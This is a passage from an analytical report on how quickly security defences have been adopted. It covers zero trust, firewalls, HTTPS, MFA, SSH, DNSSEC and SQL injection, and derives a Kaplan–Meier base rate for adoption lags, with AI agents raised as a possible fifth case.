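Neither figure is an adoption share in the sense used for firewalls. The title of Bracken's article overstates GAO's finding, because GAO compared the agencies' plans with the guidance and did not test whether any agency was blocking unauthorised requests. An agency could also do badly in the audit while making progress on its systems. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it tracks zero trust separately across its many component agencies. GAO noted that agencies were continuing to put zero trust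 in place, and that officials blamed the gaps on shortages of staff and money.

But some of the gaps are basic. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, among others, that their plans did not fully cover identifying who and what uses their systems. Without that information a policy engine can't make sound decisions, so these departments are unlikely to be enforcing zero trust everywhere.

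Old equipment is another obstacle. In Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*, one official said many agencies still rely on old data centres and mainframes, with data that may be decades old. Bordoloi (2026) reported that CISA, the government's cyber security agency, was still publishing guides in July 2026 to help agencies move away from perimeter-based security.

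The Defense Department counts zero trust activities rather than plans. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) puts the total at 152, with 91 in the "target level" due by 30 September 2027 and 61 in the "advanced level". If the department meets that deadline in full, it will have completed 60% of the activities.

Planning went smoothly here too. The head of the department's zero trust office told GovCIO Media that it had reviewed and approved 39 implementation plans since October 2023. But according to KPMG (2025), the department reported that it had completed only 14% of its target activities by the end of 2024, just over two years after publishing the strategy. To complete the other 86% in the remaining two years and nine months, it had to work nearly five times as fast. Some acceleration is likely, since much of the early work was planning, but that is a large increase to expect.

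Later reports give reason to doubt that the department will comfortably meet its deadline. In 2025 GAO found that four of its major business IT programmes had no plans for zero trust. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's networks, was looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. DISA called such a system the "critical first layer" of its zero trust architecture (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Staff already logged in with smart cards, so the department wasn't starting from nothing, but it had less than 11 months left before the deadline.

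DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, also warned that zero trust networks are hard to run. He said in a speech that giving a military command such a complex system without training was "a dream" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). A department could therefore install every component by September 2027 and still be unable to use them well.

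### What companies mean by yes

Surveys of companies give much higher figures. The research firm Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023, and 63% said their organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. In Okta's surveys, the share of organisations with a defined zero trust initiative rose from 24% in 2021 to 61% in 2023.

The speed of that rise is suspicious. On a logistic curve it has a growth rate of

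k = ln[(0.61 / 0.39) / (0.24 / 0.76)] / 2 ≈ 0.80 a year,

which is faster than for HTTPS or firewalls, although zero trust is much harder to install than either. The likely explanation is that an organisation can define an initiative in an afternoon.

Most organisations with a strategy told Gartner that it covered half or less of their environment. If 63% of all the organisations had a strategy, then fewer than 32% had one that covered more than half of their environment. The share enforcing such a strategy must have been smaller still, because organisations could answer yes if theirs was only partly implemented.

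| Meaning of "adopted" | Best available figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has a strategy or plan | 63% of organisations (late 2023), 20 of 22 US civilian agencies (2026) | whether anything has changed on the network |
| Strategy covers more than half of the environment | under 32% of organisations (late 2023) | whether the organisation has carried it out |
| Mature and measurable programme | under 1% of large enterprises (Gartner's estimate, January 2023) | how Gartner judged maturity |
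| Blocks unapproved requests almost everywhere | no reliable figure | |

The last estimate in the table comes from a January 2023 forecast, in which Gartner predicted that 10% of large enterprises would have a mature and measurable zero trust programme by 2026, up from less than 1% at the time. Less than a year separates the 1% figure from the 63% in Gartner's survey. The two figures cover somewhat different populations, but nearly all of the gap must come from how adoption is defined, because real growth can't account for such a large difference.

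Gartner expected about 90% of large enterprises to lack a mature programme 16 years after Kindervag's report. It is hard to say whether that forecast came true, because no public count seems to use the same definition and "mature" is open to interpretation, but nothing published since suggests that it was too pessimistic. The federal record makes the forecast of 10% with mature programmes look reasonable, and perhaps a little high. Agencies have had a presidential order since 2021, and 17 of the 22 still had gaps in their planning five years later. Most companies have had no such order, though they often have fewer old systems.

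If Gartner was exactly right, the ratio of enterprises with mature zero trust programmes to those without rose from 1:99 to 1:9 in the four years to the end of 2026. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate of ln 11 / 4, or 0.60 a year, and adoption would reach 50% in 2030 and 90% in 2034. These dates are highly uncertain because they rely on an estimate for the start of the period and a forecast for the end, with no measurement between them, and both points lie on the early part of the curve.

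MFA adoption gives a firmer upper limit. NIST expects a zero trust organisation to use MFA for at least some of its resources, and only 47% of UK businesses had any MFA in late 2025. The share with full zero trust must therefore have been lower, and was probably far lower.

### One defence or a label for several

The trouble with definitions raises a deeper doubt, which is whether zero trust is a single defence at all.

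There is a good case that zero trust is only a label. Rose and colleagues call it a set of guiding principles rather than one architecture, and say that many organisations already have parts of it. They describe three approaches, built around users' identities, small separate network segments, or software that reconfigures the network for each approved connection. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes how NIST engineers set out to build several versions from commercial products. Federal officials stress that no vendor sells all of it. Kindervag told Dark Reading in 2010 that the model was less about products than about trust. Most of the parts, such as MFA, certificates and logging, are older than the name and have their own adoption histories. Vendors can also put the name on products they were already selling.

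However, a company can have MFA, certificates and excellent logs without having zero trust, because it may still let anyone who has logged in move freely around the network. Zero trust adds the rule that a user's network location grants no access, and a component that applies this rule to each request. That is a real change in design, and it allowed Google's staff to work without a privileged network.

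Both arguments are right, one about single applications and the other about whole organisations. For a single application, zero trust is one defence with a simple test: whether the application refuses a request sent from inside the office network by an unapproved device or an account with no need for access. For a whole organisation, "zero trust" is a label for however many of its applications pass that test. If 60 of an organisation's 200 applications pass, it is 30% of the way there. That percentage would be far more useful than a yes or no in a survey, but nobody appears to publish it for a large population of organisations.

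Progress would be uneven even on that measure. Rose and colleagues expect organisations to move one business process at a time, and most of them to run zero trust alongside a perimeter for "an indefinite period". *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), which covers a reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform, cites experts who describe zero trust as a moving target and not an end state. A single breach is weak evidence about whether zero trust works, but if the experts are right, an organisation that qualified as mature in 2026 might not meet the standards of 2030.

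Zero trust overlaps with other defences in the reference class, such as MFA. An organisation that is slow to adopt MFA will be slow to complete zero trust for the same reason, so counting the two as separate cases partly counts the same delay twice. Zero trust should therefore carry less weight than a fully independent case.

### A wait that is still running

Zero trust is a censored case, like certificates for people, so only its minimum lag is known. There is no evidence that enforced zero trust reached 50% of any broad population, let alone 90%, by December 2026.

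| Counting from | Date | Minimum lag to 90% enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Jericho Forum founded | January 2004 | more than 22 years |
| Kindervag's first report | September 2010 | more than 16 years |
| Workable defence (NIST definition and products on sale) | 2020 | more than 6 years |

The 2004 date best fits the definition of recognition used for the other defences. Measured from 2004, the wait for a workable defence was 16 years, compared with six for firewalls and about one for HTTPS.

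Adoption since then doesn't yet look unusually slow. Firewalls took five to ten years to reach 90% of large organisations after a workable product appeared, and zero trust has had only six. If the Defense Department meets its September 2027 deadline, it will have reached its own target level after seven years, with 61 activities still to do. A forecaster should therefore enter the adoption lag as "more than six years", because entering it as six would treat an unfinished case as finished and make the base rate too short.

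## Explaining why some defences spread faster than others

Firewalls reached half of large organisations within about two years of a usable product. HTTPS took 22 years to reach half of page loads, and zero trust has not demonstrably reached half of any broad population. A forecaster needs some idea of why these lags differ before applying them to a new defence.

One economic explanation is that some defences are worth little to the people who install them first, because their value depends on how many others have them too. Ozment and Schechter (2006) built a model around this idea in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*.

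### Critical mass

In the model, each possible adopter i pays a cost c_i to install a defence and receives a benefit b_i(A), where A is the set of everyone who has installed it, including i. The benefit can grow as more people join but never shrinks:

if A ⊆ B, then b_i(B) ≥ b_i(A).

Each user adopts once b_i(A) > c_i. If all users are alike and only the share of adopters x matters, the rule becomes B(x) > c. If B(x) is below c for small x, nobody wants to go first, even though everybody would gain if they all adopted. The share at which B(x) equals c is the tipping point, or critical mass.

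Suppose a defence costs each of 1,000 companies £20,000, and is worth £1,000 to an adopter for every percentage point of companies that have it. At full adoption, it is worth £100,000 to each company. The tipping point is 20%, where the defence is worth as much as it costs.

Suppose a government pays for 10% of the companies to install the defence. The next company would get a benefit of about £10,000 at a cost of £20,000, so it declines, and adoption stays at 10%. If the government pays for 30% instead, the next company would get a benefit of £30,000 at the same cost, so it adopts. That makes the defence slightly more valuable to the others, and eventually all 1,000 have it. Each company that paid for its own installation is then £80,000 better off. The first programme would also have led to full adoption if it had paid for about 100 more companies.

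Companies have different costs, so adoption can also stop partway. If half the companies faced a cost of £120,000, the programme that started at 30% would lead the other half to adopt and then stop at 50%, because the defence is never worth more than £100,000. This is one way adoption can have a low ceiling that can't be predicted from early figures.

The tipping point also depends heavily on the shape of B(x). Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add more value than late ones:

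B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1,

where M is the benefit at full adoption. If M is 3 and the cost is still a fifth of that, or 0.6, the tipping point is (e^0.6 − 1) / (e^3 − 1), or about 4%. Starting at 10% would then have been plenty. Nobody has measured B(x) for a real defence, so the model is good for explaining why something stalled and poor for predicting where the threshold will be.

*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) found a similar threshold in simulations of Internet providers deciding whether to secure the system that routes traffic between networks. Below a certain adoption cost every provider adopted, and above it almost none did. The simulations gave every provider the same cost, which probably made the threshold sharper than it would be in practice.

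Firewalls fit the model with one small addition. Let s be the benefit to a lone adopter and g the extra benefit when everyone else has adopted. On a straight line, B(x) = s + gx, and the tipping point is

x* = (c − s) / g.

A firewall protects the company that buys it even if no other company has one. For many companies, that protection was worth more than the firewall cost, so firewalls could spread without first reaching a critical mass of users.

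Defences that prove who sent a message are also hard to enforce while few people use them. Suppose Bob's email program can check signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that claims to be from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Bob can accept unsigned messages, which gives up most of the protection, or reject them and lose email from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. Rejecting them blocks the most genuine email when adoption is low. Chrome's designers faced the same choice with unencrypted sites, and made the browser ask permission before loading them by default only after nearly all page loads used HTTPS.

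### Ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter list six strategies, each of which raises the benefit of adopting early or lowers the cost.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Everyone who refuses pays a penalty | None for the Internet, which no single government controls |
| Partial mandate | One group has to adopt, and may tip the rest | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS |
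| Bundling | The defence comes with something early adopters want | A proposed record telling browsers to insist on HTTPS, which needed secure name lookups |
| Adoption inside one organisation | The organisation gets most of the benefit internally | Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | A group agrees to adopt together | Banks working through an industry consortium |
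| Subsidy | Somebody else pays part of the cost | The US Department of Homeland Security funded free software for secure name lookups |

In the invented example, a subsidy of £12,000 per company would lower the tipping point from 20% to 8%, so adoption that starts at 10% would keep spreading.

The strategies have a mixed record. The card companies' rule got merchants and banks to adopt HTTPS, but hardly anyone else followed. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for web servers, against 40 million registered names in .com alone. Three years earlier, *The Internet is Too Secure Already* (Rescorla, 2003) had put HTTPS at only about 1% of servers. These figures add data to the long flat stretch of the HTTPS curve, when the group of adopters created by a partial mandate stayed small for years.

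IPsec, which can encrypt any Internet traffic, also did not spread beyond its first group of users. Companies adopted it to encrypt staff connections to the office network. This did not benefit anyone outside the company, so outsiders had no reason to use it.

### SSH, the fast case

In the early 1990s, administrators controlled remote computers with programs such as telnet, which sent passwords across the network unencrypted. After an attacker intercepted passwords at a Finnish university, Tatu Ylönen, who worked there, wrote an encrypted replacement called SSH and released it in July 1995.

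Rosasco and Larochelle (2003), in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, report that SSH had about 20,000 users by the end of 1995, the year of its release, and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. The number of users multiplied by about two and a half each year. Some of that growth came from the Internet getting bigger, but SSH was also displacing its rivals. By 2003, according to Rescorla, it was almost universal on Unix systems and telnet had essentially vanished. Nobody seems to have published an adoption share, but eight years from release to near-universal use is very quick compared with the other defences.

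SSH avoided a critical mass problem because it could often spread one organisation at a time. A user's program is useless without a matching one on the server, but most people had accounts on only a few machines, often all run by the same organisation. One administrator could install both ends and tell everyone to switch, whether or not the rest of the world still used telnet.

Switching to SSH was also easy. The new commands worked almost exactly like the old ones, and SSH made it simpler to display a program running on a distant machine, which had previously taken manual setup in every session. SSH also needed no certificate authority. The user's program accepted a server's key on the first connection and warned the user if the key later changed. This leaves the first connection open to an impostor, and Rescorla recalls that specialists disliked the approach at first. But it saved everyone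 the work of obtaining certificates, which was a major obstacle to the spread of encrypted email.

The older file transfer program, FTP, exposed passwords just as telnet did, and SSH came with tools that could replace it, yet FTP was still widely used in 2003. Rosasco and Larochelle point out that the replacements offered no new convenience, came in several incompatible versions and had few easy-to-use programs. The risk was also lower, because a stolen FTP password often harmed only one user, while a stolen login could endanger the whole machine. We can't tell from this comparison how much the difficulty of switching and the weak incentive each slowed the move away from FTP, but a known threat and an available defence were not enough to make people switch.

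### DNSSEC, the stalled case

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. An attacker who forges an answer can send a user to the wrong machine. DNSSEC prevents this by adding signatures. The operators of the root, the top level of DNS, sign the key for .com, the operator of .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its address. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can then check the whole chain of signatures.

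DNSSEC needs many unrelated parties to act. It protects users only if the owner of a name has signed it and a resolver checks the signature. Internet providers run most resolvers, while owners have to work through registrars, which sell names, and registries, which keep the list of names for each ending such as .com.

The current DNSSEC standard dates from 2005, and the root has been signed since 2010, according to SSAC, the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. In 2025, 36% of users had DNSSEC signatures checked and 7% of names were signed, according to APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). If the two were independent, only about 2.5% of possible pairings of a user and a name would have been protected.

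Checking has also grown slowly. York's *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World* (2021) put it at 25% to 27% in October 2021, and ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (1 of 3)* (2026) put it at 35.14% at the end of February 2026. A starting point of 26% gives a logistic growth rate of about 0.10 a year, less than a fifth of the rate for HTTPS page loads.

Adoption is highest where the fewest parties have to decide. APNIC Blog's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) found that 92% of the 1,464 top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, had signed keys in the root. An Internet provider can start checking for all its customers at once, but somebody has to set up signing for each name separately. This helps to explain why checking is well ahead of signing, which only 4.3% of .com names had in 2023. The number of parties can't be the whole explanation, since top-level registries are in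 the business of running the DNS and are more likely to care about its security.

Domain owners can see the risks of DNSSEC more easily than the benefits. In *Network Protocols and Their Use* (2019), Huston, the chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, recalls what happened when a large American provider first switched on DNSSEC checking. Many people wanted to visit a particular site because of a NASA event, but the site had a faulty key. The provider's customers could not reach it, and the provider had to choose between switching DNSSEC off and keeping a list of exceptions by hand. Huston adds that web certificates were already good enough for most purposes, so DNSSEC had little to offer browsers.

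Upkeep is another burden. Replacing a site's main DNSSEC key requires coordinating with the registry above it, and a mistake can take the site offline. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* presents an August 2026 check of 905 domains in which 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate used DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% for the largest cloud companies and 2.9% for sports brands. The groups are small and the author chose them, so only the large gaps are informative. Still, a lack of engineering skill clearly isn't the main obstacle.

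Some national registries have automated the work, much as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. Registries for endings such as .com need ICANN's approval before they can do the same, and .com has 42% of all domain names.

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected that a partial mandate for US agencies, free software and bundling would together be enough for DNSSEC to be widely adopted by those who would benefit, though they would not say how quickly. Adoption of 7% twenty years later is a poor result. This may be partly because bundling failed. The two had hoped site owners would want DNSSEC so that they could publish a trustworthy instruction to use only HTTPS, but browser makers later achieved much the same thing with a built-in list that did not need DNSSEC.

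But a defence can still spread when it depends on many parties. RPKI is a system of signed records that state which network may announce a block of Internet addresses. More than 78,000 networks take part in routing, and each depends on the others for its security. In 2019 Huston wrote that all efforts to secure routing had failed. *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World* (Osterweil, 2026) reports that 61.3% of announced address blocks had a valid record by March 2026. These records cover only the origin of a route, and networks still have to reject announcements that conflict with them. Even so, the growth of RPKI shows that routing security had not permanently stalled in 2019.

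### SQL injection, a remedy that was there from the start

The need for a critical mass of adopters can't explain why SQL injection declined slowly, because a programmer who prevents it gets the full benefit regardless of what anyone else does.

A hacker writing as Rain Forest Puppy publicly described SQL injection in 1998. If a vulnerable website looks up a customer by name, an attacker can type text that ends the name early and adds a condition that is always true, which makes the database return every customer. A parameterised query prevents this because the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the typed text separately, as data.

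A defence against SQL injection was available effectively from the start, since Java's standard database interface had offered parameterised queries since 1997. SQL injection still took two decades to become rare in websites, almost entirely because people were slow to use the defence.

SQL injection still appears regularly in new reports. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before, in a ranking based on 39,080 published flaws. OWASP (2025), a web security nonprofit, ranked injection of all kinds fifth among the risks to web applications, down from third in 2021, and described SQL injection as infrequent but serious.

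SQL injection can rank high in these lists even if few websites have the flaw. MITRE ranks types of flaw against one another, and a small fraction of an enormous amount of software still produces a lot of reports. Attackers seem to use SQL injection less than its rank suggests. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in MITRE's data were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited, compared with 20 for a related attack on operating system commands.

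The remedy spread slowly because programmers have to apply it to every query. A company with 5,000 database queries that fixes 99% of them still leaves 50 open to attack, and an attacker needs only one. Old code remains in use long after its authors have left, and new programmers copy unsafe examples. A parameter also can't stand in for a column name, so programmers have to check those names against a list of permitted ones.

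Like SQL injection, other types of flaw have persisted for years. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5% of the flaws on the government's list belong to types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA wants software makers to remove whole types of flaw during development instead of leaving customers to patch individual flaws.

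### Five causes compared

Four main cases are too few to separate five possible causes statistically. Better evidence comes from within each history, where the pace of adoption sometimes changed soon after a particular event. This evidence is strongest for defaults set by suppliers. It is good for requirements only where enforcement is automatic, and fair for cost and friction. The direct effect of incidents is doubtful.

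| Cause | Firewalls | HTTPS | Multi-factor authentication | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a lone adopter | High | High once browsers supported it | High | High, but arrives gradually |
| Cost and friction | Specialist work until 1994, then moderate | Fees and manual renewal until 2015 | An extra step for every user | Changes to every application |
| Visible incidents | Morris worm, Blaster | Firesheep, Snowden's disclosures | Mass phishing | SolarWinds |
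| Supplier defaults | Windows, 2004 | Hosting companies and browsers, from about 2015 | Google, 2021 | None |
| Requirements | Card industry standard, 2004 | Card companies' rule for merchants | Bank regulators, insurers, login providers | US federal order, 2021 |

The benefit to a lone adopter varies little among the four defences. A company that adopts MFA or zero trust gets nearly all of the benefit itself, just as it does with a firewall, so network effects can't explain why MFA spread far more slowly than firewalls. They better explain the defences that stalled, such as DNSSEC and encrypted email. We also can't compare adoption before and after a change in this benefit, because no single event suddenly changed it in any of the four cases.

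**Cost and friction.** The evidence doesn't clearly show whether lower cost and friction sped up adoption. HTTPS use rose among ordinary sites after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, but browser warnings and hosting defaults arrived in the same few years and could explain part of the rise. The share of page loads using HTTPS shows no clear change, since one logistic curve fits it from 2014 to 2020. Easier firewall products appeared in 1994, before anyone was measuring adoption.

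Other comparisons suggest that effort matters more than price. Google's login codes were free, but few account holders chose to use them. SSH and secure file transfer were also free, but the one that was easier to adopt spread much faster. Zero trust requires the most work and has made the least progress so far, though it is also the newest. These cases all fit the same explanation, but none of them separates the effect of effort from that of other factors.

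Famous incidents rarely had a visible effect on adoption. The response to Firesheep and to Snowden's disclosures, for example, was slow. Norwegian enterprises installed firewalls rapidly after the worms of 2003, but the data begin that year, so we can't tell whether they had been slower before.

Incidents may matter more for their effect on a few powerful organisations. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall a year after Blaster, and the White House ordered agencies to plan for zero trust five months after the SolarWinds discovery. Work already under way could explain some of the timing in both cases.

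MFA use among Okta's customers jumped in early 2020, following the pandemic rather than an attack. This was the sharpest jump in any of the four histories. It is hard to think of another cause that would act so fast, but this is a single case, and those companies already had the software.

Some defences spread faster because suppliers turned them on by default. Google's automatic enrolment achieved in months what years of voluntary sign-ups had not, and no other explanation is plausible because users did not make the decision. The Windows firewall default must have had the same direct effect on computers with no firewall running, although nobody measured what share of homes were already protected. The hosting companies' HTTPS defaults are weaker evidence, because their effect varied and the companies may have had different kinds of customers.

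A built-in defence can go largely unused if it isn't on by default. Rescorla reported in 2003 that almost every Wi-Fi device had weak encryption built in, but only 28% of networks used it.

Defaults increase adoption, but they are also partly a result of it. Suppliers prefer to switch a defence on by default when this will disrupt few customers. Google, for example, started with accounts that already had a recovery phone. Some defences can't be switched on by any supplier. No vendor can turn on zero trust for a customer, because the rules depend on the customer's own list of users, devices and applications.

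**Legal and contractual requirements.** The best evidence that requirements speed adoption again comes from Okta. Encouragement barely changed MFA use among its customers' administrators, while a requirement made it universal in about a year. The requirement is probably what made the last holdouts adopt MFA, but this evidence covers only one company and a technically skilled group of users. Microsoft has a similar rule for Azure, but there is no published data on adoption over time to show whether it had the same effect.

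Written requirements have done much less to spread defences. Many American banks met the 2005 guidance by using security questions, and federal agencies facing the zero trust deadline mostly produced plans. The card industry's firewall rule came after most large organisations already had firewalls. Organisations seem to do whatever the enforcer can easily check, and a regulator can check much less by reading documents than a login system can by refusing entry.

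Okta's requirement also overlaps with supplier defaults, because Okta both made the rule and ran the login system. The two best-supported causes may therefore be the same cause, namely that someone with control over the product removed the unsafe option for everyone.

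## Combining the four histories into a base rate

The causes of delay suggest which way to adjust a forecast, but the forecast needs a starting number. The table lists the best dates from the four histories, with disputed alternatives in brackets. Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) represent public key infrastructure because certificates for people have no usable record after 2003.

| | Firewalls | HTTPS | Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | Zero trust |
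|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1988 | 1994 (ordinary pages: 2010 or 2013) | 1979 (mass phishing: about 2003) | 2004 (or 2010) |
| Workable defence | 1994 (first sale: 1991) | 1995 (small sites: 2015) | about 1985 | 2020 (or 2018) |
| 50% adoption | by 1996 | early 2017 | March 2020 | not reached |
| 90% adoption | 1999 to 2004 | about 2020 | not reached | not reached |
| Default or requirement | 2004, Windows | October 2026, Chrome | from 2021, provider by provider | 2021, US agencies only |
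| Population | large organisations | page loads (Firefox for 50%, Chrome for 90%) | staff at Okta's corporate customers | any broad population |
| Quality of evidence | fair | good after 2014, poor before | good for Okta's customers, fair for others | poor |

The firewall figures come from the annual CSI/FBI survey, which its editorial director called "at best, a series of snapshots" (Route Fifty, 2000). The browser records behind the HTTPS dates are much better evidence.

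The populations don't match, so part of the difference between the lags could come from what people counted. Gordon and colleagues' 2005 survey avoids this problem because the same respondents reported on both firewalls and smart cards or one-time password tokens. Of these respondents, 97% used firewalls, and 42% used cards or tokens, up from 35% a year earlier. Tokens had been on sale for about nine years longer than usable firewalls, so MFA did spread more slowly.

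Whether MFA is still unfinished depends on the definition. In late 2025, 90% of large British businesses had it for at least one application. Sataua (2026), in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*, reports a July 2026 survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals at companies with 500 or more employees. Of these, 23% said their organisation did not require MFA across all applications and services, so at most 77% required it everywhere. Yubico and Okta, which commissioned the survey, sell login security and gain from publicising the gap, but the gap is wide enough that MFA counts as unfinished here. By the looser standard applied to firewalls, large British businesses finished adopting MFA after about 46 years.

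### Why the unfinished cases have to stay in

An average that leaves out censored cases such as zero trust, for which only a minimum lag is known, makes past defences appear to have spread faster than they did.

If ten defences all answered threats recognised in 2000, and took 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years to reach 90%, only the five fastest would have finished by the end of 2026. Those five would average 15 years, while all ten would average 27.5. A forecaster who averaged only the finished defences would therefore underestimate how long defences take, even if every measurement were accurate.

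The same thing happens with the real cases. Firewalls took about 12 years from recognition to reach 90% of large organisations, if we assume they did so in 2000, the middle of the period between the first survey above 90% and the 95% recorded in 2001. HTTPS took 26 years, so the average of the two is 19. But zero trust has not reached 90% after 22 years, nor has MFA after 47. Even if both did so tomorrow, the average of all four would be about 27 years.

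A forecaster also can't safely predict when a case that looks nearly complete will finish. Security Magazine put MFA use in the technology industry, the highest of any industry among Okta's customers, at 87% in January 2023, and Liu gives the same figure for January 2025. Okta changed its method in between, which could hide some growth, but adoption in an industry can evidently stay just below 90% for a while.

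### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops it. The formula is

S(t) = product of (1 − d_i / n_i) over all finishing times t_i up to t,

where S(t) is the estimated share of cases still unfinished after t years, d_i is the number that finish at time t_i, and n_i is the number still unfinished and under observation just before then.

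| Years since recognition | Event | Cases under observation just before | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Firewalls reach 90% | 4 | 3/4 = 75% |
| 22 | Zero trust record ends | 3 | 75% |
| 26 | HTTPS reaches 90% | 2 | 75% × 1/2 = 37.5% |
| 47 | MFA record ends | 1 | 37.5% |

The median is the time at which the unfinished share first falls to half or below. That is 26 years, or about 25 given how rough the dates are.

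The median depends on how long one defence, HTTPS, took to spread. The other three cases only establish that HTTPS is somewhere in the middle, so the median equals the HTTPS lag as long as that lag is longer than the 12 years for firewalls. It would be 18 years if HTTPS had taken 18, or 35 if HTTPS had taken 35.

The calculation also assumes that zero trust, which drops out at 22 years, has the same prospects as the cases that stay in. That is probably too optimistic, because the curve through Gartner's estimates reaches 90% of large enterprises in 2034, 30 years after the Jericho Forum was founded. If zero trust takes longer than HTTPS, exactly half the cases are still unfinished at 26 years, and "26 years or more" describes the median better than "26 years".

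If the four cases are independent draws, each is equally likely to fall above or below the true median. The chance that all four fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^4, or one in eight. So there is 87.5% confidence that the true median lies between the fastest case, at 12 years, and the slowest, at some unknown number above 47.

### Where a fifth case would rank

Forecasters usually care more about how long the next case will take than about the median of past cases. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the four old ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth in speed. It therefore has a one in five chance of spreading faster than firewalls, the fastest of the four, which took 12 years.

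A fifth defence also has a two in five chance of spreading faster than the second-fastest case. That case is HTTPS, at 26 years, unless zero trust takes less time, in which case the second-fastest time is between 22 and 26 years. The chance that a fifth defence takes more than 22 years is therefore at least 60%. This estimate does not require a curve or any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

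Combining the histories does require them to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities a forecaster assigns before seeing the results. Five cards dealt face down from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because nobody has a reason to bet on the third card over the first. They stop being exchangeable for anyone who has glimpsed the third card.

Forecasters already know quite a lot about the fifth case, AI agents. A few platforms may host most agents, which could make a defence spread very fast once it is on by default. But prompt injection has no clean fix like the parameterised query for SQL injection, which could make the wait much longer. The four past cases aren't interchangeable either, since MFA and zero trust share some of their delays.

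In order of recognition, the four lags are more than 47 years, 12, 26 and more than 22. They show no clear trend towards faster adoption, but four cases are too few to rule one out. Recent cases should count for more if, as people often argue, adoption is faster now than in the 1980s because software updates itself and companies rent services instead of running their own machines.

So the one in five figure is a starting point to adjust using specific evidence about the new case. It is still useful, because anyone who puts the chance of spreading faster than firewalls did at 70% has to explain what evidence raised their estimate from 20%.

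### Changing the inputs

An estimate from four cases should be tested by changing them one at a time.

| Change | Lags of finished cases | Median, recognition to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 26 | 26 years |
| MFA threat dated from 2003 | 12, 26 | 26 years |
| HTTPS threat dated from 2010 | 10, 12 | 12 years |
| Firewalls counted in Norwegian enterprises with 10 or more staff | 19, 26 | 26 years |
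| Firewalls counted in all British businesses | 26 | not reached |
| HTTPS counted by Firefox's old worldwide series | 12 | not reached |
| DNSSEC added as a fifth case | 12, 26 | not reached |

The choice of start date affects the median only for some defences. Moving the MFA date by 24 years doesn't change the median, because MFA has not finished spreading, but moving the HTTPS date by 16 years cuts it by more than half. The earlier HTTPS date fits the definition of recognition better, but a forecaster could reasonably start from 2010, when Firesheep exposed the risk to ordinary pages.

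Counting all British businesses instead of only large organisations has the opposite effect. Large organisations finished adopting firewalls long ago, but British businesses as a whole were at 74% some 37 years after the Morris worm. If firewalls count as unfinished, HTTPS is the only finished case, and the unfinished share never drops below two thirds, so there is no median to report. This version is too pessimistic, because some of those businesses probably have a firewall without knowing it.

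Adoption also varies by country and industry. ISRG put encrypted page loads in Firefox at close to 95% in the United States and around 80% worldwide, so by that series HTTPS had finished spreading in the United States but not worldwide. Firefox's old method undercounted, so the Chrome date is better for the main estimate. For MFA, CRN Asia's *India nears MFA saturation as enterprises shift focus to passwordless security* reports 89.4% adoption among Okta's Indian customers, just short of finished, whereas Liu gives 42% for transport and warehousing.

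Adding a stalled defence has a similar effect to widening the population. DNSSEC, the signature system for Internet names, has been unfinished since its first standard appeared in 1997. Including this one case leaves 53% of cases unfinished at 26 years, so the median completion time no longer falls within the record.

### The defences nobody remembers

That last test points to a selection bias. People remember these four defences because they became important, and a random sample of everything security specialists have recommended would surely contain more failures.

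Using HTTPS to represent public key infrastructure makes this worse, because HTTPS is the most successful use of certificates. If the example were certificates for people instead, firewalls would be the only finished case and the unfinished share would stay at 75% indefinitely.

Nobody knows what share of recommended defences never spread. As an illustration, we can use the 40% of curriculum teams in Kahneman's story that never finished. If 40% of defences never reach 90%, and the rest follow the Kaplan–Meier curve, the chance of reaching 90% within 12 years falls from 25% to 15%, and the chance within 26 years falls from 62.5% to 37.5%. Curriculum writing is a poor guide to computer security, so only the direction of the change means much.

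Some selection works in the opposite direction, because people forget a problem when a defence against it spreads quickly and without fuss. SSH went from release to near-universal use on Unix systems in eight years, and it rarely appears in lists of security's great struggles. Adding it would leave the median wait from a workable defence to 90% adoption at 25 years, but adding a handful of similar cases would lower it. Failures are probably more common than quiet successes, though this is a guess.

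### The wait for a defence that works

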